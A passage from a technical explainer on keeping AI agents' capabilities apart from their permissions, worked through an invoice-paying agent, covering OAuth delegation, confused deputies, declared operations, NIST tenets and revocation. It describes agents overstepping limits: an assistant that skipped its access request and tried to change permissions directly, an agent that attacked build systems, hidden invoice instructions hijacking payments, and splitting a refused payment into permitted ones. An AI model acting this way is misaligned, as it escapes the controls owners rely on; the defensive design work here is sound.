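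| Macaroons | Only with the issuer's secret key | Poor | Expiry or an online check | 2014 design, in use at some online services |
| UCAN | Possible for anyone with the public keys | Good, if both sides support it | Cancellations must reach each service | Community specification |
| Identity-bound capability tokens | Possible, but then hard to cancel | Good in principle | Short lifetimes or a check of the chain | September 2026 proposal |

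For the invoice agent, OAuth tokens with `authorization_details` are the best choice. The firm needs to cancel permissions quickly, which favours looking up the grant on its server over embedding it in the token, and it can find staff who know how to run OAuth. Capability tokens would be better for agents that often lose their connection or have to delegate many times an hour without waiting for a server.

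### Granting permission across organisations

Suppose the invoice agent now has to ask the bank's payment agent to make a transfer. The bank has no reason to accept the firm's tokens, because its server didn't issue them.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution based on token exchange. The invoice agent exchanges its token at the firm's server for a signed authorisation addressed to the bank's server. The bank's server checks the authorisation and issues its own access token, so the bank's other systems never have to interpret a token from the firm. The bank still has to decide in advance to accept authorisations from the firm's server.

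This is the most mature option for use between organisations. Schwenkschuster and colleagues completed version 17 on 19 July 2026, and by August the draft was in the queue for publication as a standard. According to an IETF summary, it has strong support and many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login server.

Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, go further by specifying how much permission survives when it passes between organisations. Their draft, version 01 of 4 August, is an individual submission that the IETF hasn't adopted. If agent A delegates to agent B, then B's permission is

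D ∩ P ∩ G ∩ R

where D is what A may pass on, P is what B's own credential permits, G is what A actually delegated, and R is the most that the receiving organisation allows. The symbol ∩ means that only permissions in all four sets count. Suppose the invoice agent may pass on payments of up to €500, the bank's agent may handle up to €1,000, the invoice agent delegates €300, and the bank allows outside firms €250. The bank's agent may then pay

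min(500, 1000, 300, 250) = €250.

Including P prevents a weak agent from becoming powerful by accepting someone else's permission. But a new sub-agent with no permissions of its own can't receive any until someone issues it a credential, which is awkward if the sub-agent exists for only a few seconds. Capability tokens don't have this problem because the delegation itself supplies the permission.

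The formula also assumes that both organisations mean the same thing by each permission. If `payments.write` covers supplier invoices at the firm and every kind of transfer at the bank, matching the names would give the agent more access than finance intended. Diaconu and colleagues therefore forbid servers from assuming that terms have the same meaning, and recommend an explicit translation between the two sets of terms. A server must also keep a list of the organisations it trusts.

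Each delegation produces a record of who delegated what to whom, when, and for how long. The record is cryptographically linked to the earlier ones, so an investigator can follow a payment back to the person who started the task. An agent may delegate only if its credential allows it, and the credential can limit both the number of further steps and the organisations involved. Bucci and colleagues' objection to bans also applies to these limits, which stop delegations that go through the system but not an agent that forwards requests outside it.

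### Competence as a condition

Evidence about what an agent can do may properly influence what somebody allows it to do. The owner of a van might lend it only to people with a driving licence, but a licence alone doesn't entitle anyone to take the van.

Finance could similarly require an attested score of at least 190 out of 200 before it lets any agent pay invoices. The invoice agent's credential records a score of 192, which meets this requirement. Finance then decides whether to issue a grant and on what terms. Without a grant, the agent is not allowed to pay any invoices, even with a score of 200.

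Finance can check the credential once, before it signs the grant, or the grant can state the condition and the payment system can check the credential with each request. Bucci and colleagues describe a policy of the second kind for people, where a system accepts a delegated permission only with proof that the user has passed a training course. The person who delegates the permission need not know about the rule. Checking each request also catches a credential that expires during the grant, but this matters little when a grant lasts eight hours.

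The evidence has to concern the task in question. South and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses. The agent logs in with the doctor's credentials, so the medical portal treats it as having a doctor's abilities and gives it every record, including a video assessment it can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested human review of the video. An invoice agent's good score is likewise weak evidence of whether it would obey instructions hidden in an attachment, so finance should ask for a separate test of that.

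The acceptable error rate depends on the limits in the grant. Suppose the agent handles 50 invoices a day and gets 4% of the payments wrong, or two a day. With a limit of €500 a payment, those two errors could cost up to €1,000. If finance raised the limits to €5,000 a payment and €20,000 a day, the same two errors could cost up to €10,000. The agent would be just as competent, but finance would have good reason to require a higher score.

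Evidence of dangerous capabilities can justify granting an agent less permission. Finance might allow the agent with the €50,000 tool only €200 a payment until someone replaces the tool, while the agent with the €500 tool gets the full €500. But the restriction has to fit the danger. An agent that can break into other computers needs restricted network access, because a lower payment limit would not stop it from doing so. Giving less permission to agents with worrying test results also gives their publishers a reason to avoid the tests, so Finance should assume the worst about missing results, as the bank does about missing claims.

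### Grants that are too broad

Grants often start narrow and then grow. Bucci and colleagues describe a user who gives a new agent few permissions and carefully considers each request for more. The user approves nearly all of them, begins to click "OK" without reading, and finally grants broad permissions to stop the interruptions. Deville estimates that a company with 100 employees, each using three AI assistants, might run 3,000 agent instances a day. If each instance asked for permission only once, every employee would have to consider 30 requests a day.

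There are few measurements of how often agents have more permission than they need. Diaconu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of remote MCP servers, but don't give its sample size or percentages. It found that a large fraction of the servers offered tools without authentication, and that those using OAuth commonly had flaws. This is a different problem, because a server that lets anyone in hasn't granted a particular agent too much permission. The finding that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions is more relevant, since it compares permissions held with permissions used, but it covers cloud accounts in general, not agents specifically.

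Diaconu and colleagues describe an agent that attacked the automated build systems of several technology companies in early 2026 and ran its own code on some of them. The agent held valid credentials throughout, and they attribute the incident to a lack of checks on scope and intent. The incident shows that an agent with valid credentials can still do harm, but it doesn't show how often agents are given excessive permissions.

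The firm can compare the permissions it has granted with the payment log to see how they are used. If the invoice agent is allowed to start, change and cancel transfers but has only started them, two of its three permissions are unused. If its largest legitimate payment in three months was €340, finance could consider a limit of €350. An unused permission might still be needed, for instance to cancel a mistaken transfer. Frequent use doesn't prove that a permission was right to grant, because the agent might be using one it should never have had.

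Some permissions are hard to define in advance. In one of Deville's examples, an agent books a rental car to match a flight, and the flight then becomes unavailable. The agent needs to cancel the car booking, but nobody could have named that booking in the original grant, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad. Deville suggests that the rental company issue a new permission with each booking, allowing only the agent that made the booking to cancel it, and only until pickup. Similarly, each time a transfer is scheduled, the firm's payment system could issue permission to cancel that transfer until the money leaves the account.

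## Checking a request before the agent acts

At 09:00 the invoice agent has its grant for the day, and a €420 invoice arrives from a listed supplier. Handling it involves two decisions that need different evidence. A scheduler has to choose which agent will handle the invoice, and the payment system has to decide whether to make the payment the agent requests.

### Choosing an agent and allowing an action

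The scheduler needs capability claims to choose an agent. If the firm runs three invoice agents, the scheduler can compare their error rates, running costs and the currencies their tools can send. Self-declared claims are often good enough for this, because a bad choice usually wastes only time. The scheduler can also read each agent's grant to avoid sending a €900 invoice to an agent with a €500 limit, but choosing an agent doesn't give it permission to pay.

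The payment system has to check permissions to see whether the people with authority over the money have allowed this payment. The agent's skill at reading invoices doesn't affect that.

Choosing an agent can also cause harm, because an agent that falsely advertises a skill can collect confidential data. Sending a contract to an outside agent is therefore a separate action that needs the contract owner's permission.

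### The rule for a single request

The payment system can decide each request with one rule:

Allowed = R ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ∩ D

The payment system allows a request only if it is in R, D and every G. R is the set of requests that the resource owner's policy accepts. Each G is the set that one grant in the delegation chain accepts. D is the set that fits the operation the caller declared in advance. If the caller declared nothing, D contains every request and so has no effect.

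Suppose finance's standing policy (R) allows payments of up to €5,000 to registered suppliers. The clerk's permission (G₁) covers two cost centres and payments of up to €1,000. The agent's grant (G₂) covers payments to suppliers on list 12 until 16:00, up to €500 each and €2,000 a day.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends the same approach in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). He would attach the person's identity to each request alongside the agent's own. For an agent that works for the whole business, such as one that sorts support tickets, only the agent's own permissions apply.

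When an agent holds several grants, the payment system should apply the rule to one chain at a time. Suppose the invoice agent also has a grant to pay the landlord up to €2,000. If the payment system took the payee from one grant and the amount from the other, it would let the agent send €2,000 to a supplier, which neither grant allows. The agent should therefore specify in each request which grant it is using.

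### A test for the separation

Capability claims don't appear anywhere in the rule. This gives a practical test of whether a system keeps "can" and "may" apart: adding a self-declared capability to an agent's record must never enlarge the set of requests that the system allows. If C is the set of self-declared claims and c is a new one, then

Allowed(C ∪ {c}) ⊆ Allowed(C)

The test allows the set to shrink. For example, a bank might refuse all payments from an agent whose tool is recorded as having no daily ceiling, which would be a sensible use of a capability claim.

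To run the test, the firm could replay a month of requests against a copy of the payment system, then add "can transfer up to €5,000,000" to the agent's record and replay them again. If the system now allows a request it refused before, it is treating a claim as a permission. The test covers only the claims and requests in the replay, so the firm should include many requests the system ought to refuse.

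A service would fail if it accepted payments from any agent whose token lists `bank-transfer`. Software would also fail if it skipped a clerk's confirmation because a downloaded skill lists the payment tool under `allowed-tools`.

The test covers only self-declared claims because an attested claim may properly enlarge the set of approved requests. For example, if finance requires a test score for payment, a new credential can get a refused request approved. But the payment system has to check who signed the score. Otherwise, an agent could meet the requirement by writing a perfect score in its own record.

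### Four requests from the invoice agent

In the table, every supplier is on list 12, every invoice belongs to one of the clerk's cost centres, and it is before 16:00.

| Request | Already spent that day | Limit that matters | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €420 | €600 | None, since the total would be €1,020 | Allow |
| €900 | €600 | €500 a payment | Refuse or send for approval |
| €450 | €1,700 | €2,000 a day, since the total would be €2,150 | Refuse |
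| €300 to a supplier that takes only dollars | €600 | None | Allow, but the payment fails |

**The €420 payment** is in every set. The payment system should reserve the €420 as soon as it allows the request, before sending the money. Otherwise, if the agent had already spent €1,700 and two sub-agents each asked for €200 at the same time, each check would calculate a new total of €1,900, but the two payments would bring the actual total to €2,100.

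**The €900 payment** is within finance's policy and the clerk's limit but not the agent's grant. The payment system can refuse it or ask a finance officer to approve it. Approval should create a new grant for this one payment rather than switch the rule off, and the payment system should then check the request against the chain that includes the new grant. Finance also has to decide whether the €900 counts towards the day's €2,000.

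Biometric Update's opinion piece *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes how such an approval could work when an employee, Emily, asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The system accepts a matching request only once. If the reply gets lost and the assistant tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating another request. The same precaution would stop the invoice agent from paying €900 twice after a network failure.

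The confirmation also has to come from a person. If the agent can press the approval button itself, a recorded approval isn't evidence that a person gave it. For riskier requests, the piece therefore recommends a confirmation that an agent can't produce, such as a tap on a security key or a biometric check.

The agent may normally make payments like the €450 one, and this payment would have been allowed if spending had stood at €1,500. The grant hasn't changed, but the set of requests it allows has, so the payment system must apply the rule when the payment is made, not when it issues a token.

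The €300 payment passes every check and then fails because the tool can't send dollars. The payment system should release the €300 it reserved, or the failed payment will still count against the agent's daily allowance. It should also report "unable" rather than "refused", because a clerk who sees "refused" may ask finance for wider permissions, which wouldn't help. The scheduler could have avoided the failure by reading the `cannot` line of the capability part.

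### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate permission on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. The compiling service that used Bob's permission to overwrite a log for Alice is an example. An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because any text it reads might influence what it does next.

Suppose a clerk with no authority over the marketing budget asks the invoice agent to pay a €280 marketing bill. If the payment system checks only the agent's grant, it will pay. The rule prevents this by also checking the clerk's permission, which doesn't cover marketing. But if the agent also holds a grant from the marketing clerk, the model might name that grant in the request, and every check would pass. The firm's ordinary software should therefore use the requester's login to select the grant, and the model shouldn't be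 able to change that selection.

The supplier list helps against outsiders. If an outsider forges an invoice for €450 payable to an unknown account, the payment isn't in G₂, however convincing the invoice is. This works only if the list includes each supplier's account number, because otherwise the forger can use a real supplier's name with a different account.

The rule doesn't help when the harmful request is in every set. A dishonest supplier on list 12 could send a €450 invoice for goods that it never delivered, and the payment system would not flag it. Only a check against the delivery records would reveal the fraud.

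The check also doesn't stop an agent from splitting a forbidden action into permitted ones. If the invoice agent is refused a €900 payment, it might try two payments of €450, and the rule would allow both. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) leaves this problem unsolved in its design for agents that share data between companies. Lee and Lee think it is probably the most important of the threats they leave open, because planning agents are meant to break goals into permitted steps. The firm can close this gap by limiting the total per invoice as well as each payment, but it can't foresee every way of dividing a task.

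Software that protects a credential can become a confused deputy itself. Many firms keep keys away from the agent by having a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service, add the key to each request. Thakker supports this because the agent can't leak a key it never sees, but he warns that a proxy that adds the key to any request will also add it to a hijacked agent's requests. He recommends that the proxy identify each agent, give it the least access it needs and contact only approved destinations, which in effect means the proxy has to apply the rule before it adds the key.

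### Keeping the decision away from the model

The firm could put the rule in the agent's standing instructions, but the model might not follow it. Lee and Lee cite a study in which agents made unauthorised tool calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only a prompt restrained them. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rates to between 4.0% and 37.0%. When a proxy removed the forbidden tools, the rate was necessarily zero, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The useful finding is how poorly the prompts worked.

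Lee and Lee tested two ways of applying instructions to protect certain data fields. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the instructions were in the prompt, and in none when software applied them to each tool call. But confidential values stored outside the named fields got past the software in all seven cases that tested this. A payment system that checks the payee field but not the free-text reference would have the same weakness, because an agent could use the reference to disclose confidential information to a supplier.

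The rule also gives no protection if the agent can change R or G. Lee and Lee propose that an agent should be subject to policy and never its author. An agent may draft a policy, but only a person can approve it for use, and the publishing system requires proof of that approval. They show that, under these conditions, no sequence of the agent's own actions can change the policy. This requirement is stronger than the separation test, which concerns only what the agent claims about itself.

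They acknowledge that an agent could still influence the person who approves its draft. To see what a reviewer might miss, they made 90 edits to a sample agreement, one at a time, and evaluated each on 344,512 requests. Seventy-five changed what the agreement allowed or required. Six of these changed only how a data field was classified, not the policy text, and a program that compared the old and new text did not flag any of the six.

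The invoice agent's grant has the same weak point. It names `supplier-list-12`, so anyone who adds a payee to that list widens the grant without editing it. If the invoice agent also maintains the list, it can add a payee and then pay that payee. Finance should approve changes to the list as carefully as it approves the grant, or include a hash of the list in the grant so that a changed list no longer matches.

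All this review takes time. Lee and Lee estimate that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations. That range is too wide for planning, but it suggests that the workload would be significant.

### Pausing a task to ask for authorisation

When the invoice agent works for another agent, the finance officer who could approve the €900 payment may be several steps away. Version 1.0 of A2A has a task state for this, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. Suppose a clerk asks a bookkeeping agent to settle the month's bills, and the bookkeeping agent passes the invoices on:

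1. The invoice agent reaches the €900 invoice, sets its task to this state and adds a message explaining what it needs.
2. The bookkeeping agent can't approve the payment either, so it sets its own task to the same state.
3. The request reaches the clerk, who approves it or takes it to someone in finance who can.
4. The authorisation passes back to the invoice agent, which continues.

The protocol doesn't define the authorisation in the last step. AGNTCY quotes a working draft of the specification that leaves the authorisation's scope, format, validity and cancellation to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension. The draft forbids agents from treating the pause itself as authorisation, and they can't assume that a credential they obtain this way covers later messages on the same task. If the clerk approves the €900 invoice and a second invoice for €700 follows,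 the invoice agent has to ask again unless somebody has defined the approval more broadly.

Frequent pauses can also lead people to approve requests without reading them. NIST compares this risk to an attack in which a criminal sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. If the invoice agent handles 50 invoices a day and three exceed the €500 limit, a finance officer can examine each of the three. With a €50 limit, most of the day's invoices might need approval, and the officer would probably read few of them properly.

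### Task-based access control

AGNTCY's software includes a policy system called task-based access control. An administrator writes rules for the calling agent. Each rule names tools, allows or denies them, and can require human approval. The software checks the rules at every call, so a new rule can take effect on the next call without waiting for a token to expire.

Despite its name, the system currently controls tools rather than tasks. Its `Tasks` field holds tool names such as `gmail_find_email`. AGNTCY says it can enforce an agent's standing permissions, but permissions that last only for a single task are still under development.

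The rules that AGNTCY describes contain no amounts, so a rule that allows the invoice agent to use the payment tool would allow it to pay €50,000 as well as €420. The payment system would still have to apply finance's limits. Requiring approval for every payment wouldn't fully solve this. The approval notice, sent to a person's registered device, shows the calling agent, the agent or server it is calling, and the tool. An officer who saw only those three items couldn't tell a €420 payment from a €900 one.

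### Declaring the operation in advance

Rules of this kind work for tool calls, which include the tool's name, but not for tasks that one agent sends to another over A2A. An A2A request doesn't specify the skill, so a policy engine has no skill name to look up.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares what it wants done. The bookkeeping agent could attach this to its message:

```json
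"metadata": {
  "https://example.org/a2a/declared-operation/v1": {
    "skillId": "check-invoice",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "resources": ["invoice:4471"]
  }
}
```

This declaration supplies the set D in the rule. Suppose invoice 4471 contains a hidden instruction to pay a listed supplier €450. The payment is in R and in both grants, but it isn't in D, because the bookkeeping agent asked only for the invoice to be read. The declaration can stop a confused deputy that would pass every other check if the payment system receives the declaration. If it stays with the invoice agent, it is enforced only by the model that the attacker has deceived.

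AGNTCY insists that a declaration may only narrow what the caller was already permitted to do. With an intersection, this follows automatically, since R ∩ G ∩ D can't be larger than R ∩ G. A careless developer might instead treat the declaration as proof of permission and compute

(R ∩ G) ∪ D

The bookkeeping agent could then get permission for a €5,000 transfer just by declaring it. AGNTCY warns of this error, in which a caller gains a power by claiming to have it.

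A caller can also declare less than it asks for, for instance by declaring "read" but requesting a payment in the message text. The receiving agent must therefore compare the declaration with the work it does, and refuse or pause if they disagree. A dishonest caller could also omit the declaration, so the extension is most useful between honest agents guarding against deception. An agent that doesn't support the extension ignores the declaration and works as before. This would make gradual adoption easier, but it means a caller can't assume the receiving agent will enforce its limits.

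The table gives the state of these pieces as AGNTCY described them in August 2026.

| Piece | Status |
|---|---|
| Pausing a task to request authorisation | In A2A 1.0 |
| Passing that request up a chain of agents | In A2A 1.0 |
| Rules for each tool, with optional human approval | In AGNTCY's released software |
| Link between AGNTCY's approvals and the A2A pause | Not built |
| Declared-operation extension | Proposed, not registered |
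| Standard format for permission tied to one task | In development |

The last item would combine the agent's identity, the task's number, the permitted actions and resources, limits on delegation, and a short lifetime in one object that a payment system could check. The clerk's original request, "settle the month's bills", is free text, so it would help the person deciding but couldn't be part of the check. Until these pieces exist, a firm can apply the rule at its own payment system, where each request already includes a payee and an amount.

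### NIST's ten design tenets

Booth and three co-authors published NIST's ten design tenets for agent identity systems on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should get involved when the stakes rise, and the system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter. The tenets also distinguish what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try.

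NIST intends the tenets to work together, with organisations applying them according to the risk of each agent's transactions, its environment and the tools it can use. For example, stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. Deterministic decisions always give the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, which rules out asking a language model to judge each payment. The payment system's rule can supply all four measures except least privilege, which depends on how narrowly finance defines the grants.

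The tenets are a starting point, not a standard that a firm can buy products to meet. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten. Co-author Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents to NIST favored adapting existing standards than replacing them. Since its February concept paper, the project has expanded to cover consumer uses as well as enterprise ones. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems.

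The tenet about permission and attempts is easy to confuse with the distinction between permission and capability. An agent's attempts depend on the model's choice at that moment, while its capabilities are the same whether or not it uses them. On most days the invoice agent doesn't try to send €12,000 to an unlisted account. A forged invoice might make it try, without changing its capabilities or permissions.

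A firm could satisfy this tenet without knowing anything about its agent's capabilities. It would only have to let a separate system, rather than the model, decide which attempts succeed. That system would refuse a €12,000 payment regardless of how much the tool could pay.

The firm should record the agent's attempts separately. In one test of an enterprise assistant, described in the same opinion piece as Emily's request, a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that a deadline was near. The assistant skipped the access request it was supposed to file and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to. If the invoice agent's log showed refused attempts like this, the firm should add the tendency to the known limits in the capability part. But the log wouldn't prove that the agent could have completed the action. For example, an attempt to send €80,000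 would have failed at the payment tool even if the payment system had allowed it.

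## Updating and revoking the record

If the firm adds a newly discovered weakness to the invoice agent's capability part, finance has to issue a new grant with the new hash, even though what the agent may pay hasn't changed. The grant ends at 16:00 every day without any change in what the agent can do.

Expiry also works differently for grants and capability claims. Once a grant expires, the payment system refuses every request under it. An expired capability claim may still be true, since the payment tool doesn't lose its €50,000 ceiling just because the entry has expired. The bank should therefore treat the claim as missing rather than assume that the tool is no longer dangerous.

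An agent's capabilities can change without anyone at the firm noticing, whereas a permission normally changes because somebody with authority decided to change it. The Coalition for Secure AI lists an agent's memory among the things that change while it runs, unlike its code hash or model version. If the invoice agent finds a web-shop password in an email and saves it in its notes, it can place orders that it couldn't place in the evaluator's test, even though its model and tools are the same. The firm can't retest the agent after every note, but it can stop the agent from storing passwords and run each scheduled test both with an empty memory and with a copy of the current one.

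### What each event requires

In the table, "retest" means repeating the tests behind the affected claims, "re-sign" means signing a new version of the capability part, and "reissue" means replacing the grant with one that contains the new hash.

| Event | Capability part | Permission part |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Retest the claims that depend on the model, then re-sign | Suspend, then reissue after the retest |
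| Tool added | Test the tool alone and with the others, then re-sign | Reissue, without permission for the new tool unless its owner grants it |
| Agent's key stolen | Replace the key and re-sign; retest if any files changed | Revoke at once, then reissue for the new key |
| Task finished | Nothing | Revoke, or let the grant expire if it has only minutes left |
| Owner changed | Re-sign; retest if the new owner changes the tools or instructions | Revoke, and let the new owner decide afresh |
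| Failed audit | Revoke the claims that failed, and retest after repairs | Revoke or reduce until then |

A stolen key lets a thief pose as the agent, though it doesn't change what the agent can do. Revoking the current grant isn't enough, because the thief could use the key to request another grant. South warns that an agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems after its credentials are revoked. If the firm is retiring the agent, it should delete the agent's account, tell every connected system to remove the agent from its access lists, and transfer anything the agent owns.

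The Coalition for Secure AI allows old credentials to keep working for a short grace period after a routine key change, but a grace period after a theft would mainly help the thief.

The response to a failed audit should depend on what failed. If the running model doesn't match its signed manifest, nobody knows what is running, and the Coalition would immediately block the agent from high-impact actions and begin revocation. If the audit shows that the agent misreads more invoices than stated in its record, finance could instead require a person to approve each payment until the evaluator has tested a repair.

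### When a hosted model changes without notice

The firm can't detect a change to its rented model from the manifest's hashes. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters in the agent's identity document, so that any modification invalidates the identity. The firm can't do this because it never sees the parameters. The rule would also be too strict for this agent, because its payment ceiling comes from the tool, not the model.

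It is better to invalidate each claim when something it depends on changes. The €50,000 ceiling should remain valid after a model update but not after a change to the payment tool's code. The score of 192 out of 200 depends on the model, the standing instructions and the harness, so a known change to any of these should invalidate it. The web-shop result, "not observed in 60 attempts", should lapse whenever the model changes, because a better model might succeed.

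These rules work only if someone announces the change. The firm could ask the provider to keep a fixed version available and give notice before withdrawing it. It could also rerun a sample of old invoices each day. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 4%, the firm tests 50 randomly chosen invoices a day, and six or more errors trigger an alarm. A false alarm would occur on about 1.4% of days. If a silent update raised the error rate to 10%, the test would have a 38% chance of detecting it on the first day and about a 91% chance within five days, assuming independent samples. A smaller increase could go unnoticed for weeks.

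The expiry date therefore has to limit how long an undetected change can matter. Three months is too long for an accuracy claim about a rented model, unless the provider promises to keep that version unchanged for the whole period. One month would be more reasonable. The record should still give the test date, so the bank can see that the score describes the agent as it was on 26 October.

### Ways to withdraw a grant or claim

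**Short expiry** lets the firm revoke the agent's permission without sending a cancellation message. The firm issues tokens that last five minutes, and the server refuses to renew them when finance wants to stop the agent. Because the agent must renew its token every five minutes, a server outage soon stops legitimate payments too.

In **token introspection**, the payment system queries the issuer's server about a token before relying on it, so this method has the same benefits and drawbacks as a record that points to a stored grant.

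**A status list** lets a verifier check many credentials with one download. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a W3C Recommendation since 15 May 2025, gives each credential a numbered position in a string of bits, where 1 means revoked and 0 means not revoked. The issuer signs and publishes the list, and each credential contains the list's address and its own position. A list must have room for at least 131,072 credentials, which takes 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if the issuer has revoked only a handful.

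The issuer can see that someone downloaded the list but not which entry they wanted. This protects privacy only if many credentials in active use share the list. An evaluator that has certified thousands of agents can publish such a list. If a firm publishes a list for its own three agents, the other 131,069 positions are empty, so the firm knows that every download concerns one of those three.

Besides revocation, which is permanent, a status list can indicate suspension, which is reversible and so suits an accuracy claim awaiting a retest. A "refresh" status means that a newer credential is available, but the old one remains valid. Longley and colleagues stress that the status concerns the credential, not the fact behind it. A university might revoke a digital diploma because someone compromised its signing method, but the graduate would still have the degree. Similarly, if the evaluator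 revokes the invoice agent's test result, the bank shouldn't conclude that the agent can no longer pay invoices.

One party can also issue the credential while another publishes its status. The firm could then let its IT duty desk suspend a grant at night, although only finance can issue one. A mistaken suspension delays some payments, while a mistaken grant can lose money.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies a similar list that also works for OAuth access tokens. Version 21 of the draft, dated 21 June 2026, is queued for publication as an internet standard.

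**Key revocation** withdraws trust from everything that depends on a key. If the firm revokes the agent's key, the agent can't use any grant tied to it. If someone steals the evaluator's signing key and the evaluator has to revoke it, the test results of all its customers come into doubt. Results signed before the theft may be genuine, but the thief can backdate a forgery, so the bank needs independent evidence of when the evaluator signed each result.

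| Method | Delay before it takes effect | If the issuer's server is down | What the issuer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Up to the token's lifetime | The agent stops when its token expires | When the agent renews |
| Introspection | Until the next check | Payments stop | Which token each verifier checks, and when |
| Status list | Usually up to the refresh interval | Verifiers can use a saved list until it expires | Who downloaded the list, but not for which entry |
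| Key revocation | Until verifiers refresh their saved keys | Verifiers may keep trusting a saved key | Which keys verifiers look up, if it hosts them |

The issuer can also send cancellations to verifiers without waiting for them to ask. Otsuka and colleagues describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which notifies subscribed services when an issuer withdraws access. This is fast and needs no lookup for each payment. But a message can get lost, and a bank that hasn't subscribed receives nothing, so the firm still needs tokens that expire quickly.

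### What the agent can spend after a revocation

Suppose finance revokes the grant at 11:00, when the agent has spent €750 of its €2,000. The payment system refreshes its status list every 15 minutes, so it may accept the grant until 11:15. The most the agent can still spend is

min(remaining allowance, spending rate × delay)

The remaining allowance is €1,250. The agent usually spends €2,000 in eight hours, or €250 an hour. A hijacked agent could spend much faster, so the table also covers one that sends €500 every ten seconds.

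| | Status list, 15 minutes | Eight-hour token, five hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | €62.50 | €1,250 |
| Hijacked agent | €1,250 | €1,250 |
| Hijacked agent, no running total | €45,000 | €900,000 |

The status list prevents 95% of the loss if the agent is making mistakes at its usual pace. It may not help at all against a hijacker, who can use up the allowance with three payments in less than a minute. Then only the daily limit keeps the loss down to €1,250, and only if the payment system keeps a running total. Without a running total, the loss depends heavily on the refresh interval, as the last row shows.

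Smaller grants are a better defence against hijacking than faster cancellation. If finance divided the day into four two-hour grants of €500, a hijacker could take at most €500, provided that finance noticed in time to withhold the next grant. South suggests limiting the number of operations, because the limit works even if a cancellation arrives late. A grant for two payments of up to €500 each would cap the loss at €1,000. Introspection could reduce spending after 11:00 almost to zero, but it wouldn't recover anything the agent spent before finance noticed.

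The 15-minute figure also depends on when the issuer publishes and when the verifier refreshes. Suppose the issuer signs a new list only every 15 minutes. Finance revokes the grant just after the 11:00 list comes out, and the payment system downloads that list at 11:14. If it keeps the list for 15 minutes from the download, it won't see the revocation until 11:29. Looker and colleagues describe a stricter method for critical uses, which counts the 15 minutes from when the issuer signed the list. The payment system would then look for a new list at about 11:15. The firm could also publish a new list as soon as it revokes a grant, which would limit the delay to 15 minutes even if the payment system counted from the download.

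A failed download can extend the delay further. The draft gives each list a `ttl`, after which the verifier should look for a newer list, and an `exp`, after which it must not rely on the old one. If `ttl` is 15 minutes but `exp` is a day away, an attacker who blocks the download could keep a revoked grant in use until 16:00. For payments, the firm should set `exp` shortly after the next list is expected and accept that a long outage will stop the agent.

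### Revoking a sub-agent's permission

The invoice agent has given its sub-agent a €300 token for utility bills. When finance revokes the invoice agent's grant, the sub-agent should lose its permission, because the invoice agent can't share a permission it no longer has. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that a revocation anywhere in a chain invalidate every delegation below it. But the payment system can follow this recommendation only if it can trace the sub-agent's token to the grant it came from.

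Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that every token refer to its parent, so that the payment system can check the whole chain back to the original grant. Revoking a token at any level then stops all the agents below it. In their travel example, the user can stop the whole trip by revoking the coordinating agent's token. However, each level adds a lookup. If each lookup took 50 milliseconds, a chain of four would take 200, which is acceptable for a payment but may be too slow for an agent that makes hundreds of small requests.

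Five-minute tokens avoid these lookups, but only if no token expires after its parent. In a three-level chain where each agent can issue a full five-minute token just before its own expires, the last agent could keep working for almost 15 minutes after finance stops renewing the first token. If every token has to expire no later than its parent, the whole chain stops within five minutes.

Subramanian and Sengupta's third option is a cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that represents all the valid tokens. Each token includes a proof that it belongs to the set, and the proof fails after a revocation. Subramanian and Sengupta consider this complex to manage, and Looker and colleagues note that, as of 2026, such methods still have trouble with large numbers of tokens and lack a standard.

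South calls revocation through chains of offline tokens a largely unsolved problem. If the sub-agent holds a token that the bank checks offline, it can keep paying bills after the firm has shut down the invoice agent. The person who stopped the invoice agent may not know the sub-agent exists. The bank may also have issued its own token in exchange for the firm's authorisation, and cancelling the authorisation doesn't automatically cancel that token. The firm should therefore list every delegation under the grant's number, notify the bank directly, and treat the incident as open until the last token has expired.

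Some payments will already be in progress when permission is revoked. The Coalition permits a grace period for unfinished operations but favours rapid revocation when the risk is high. For the invoice agent, the payment system should cancel any scheduled transfer that hasn't left the account, but revocation can't reverse transfers that have already gone out.

### Establishing later what the record contained

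Suppose the agent pays a supplier €420 at 11:10, ten minutes after finance revoked the grant. An investigator who looks only at today's records will find a revoked grant and a completed payment, and may blame the payment system for ignoring the revocation. A log entry like this invented one would show what happened:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-20T11:10:04Z",
  "agent": "example-firm:invoice-agent-7",
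  "on_behalf_of": "clerk-22",
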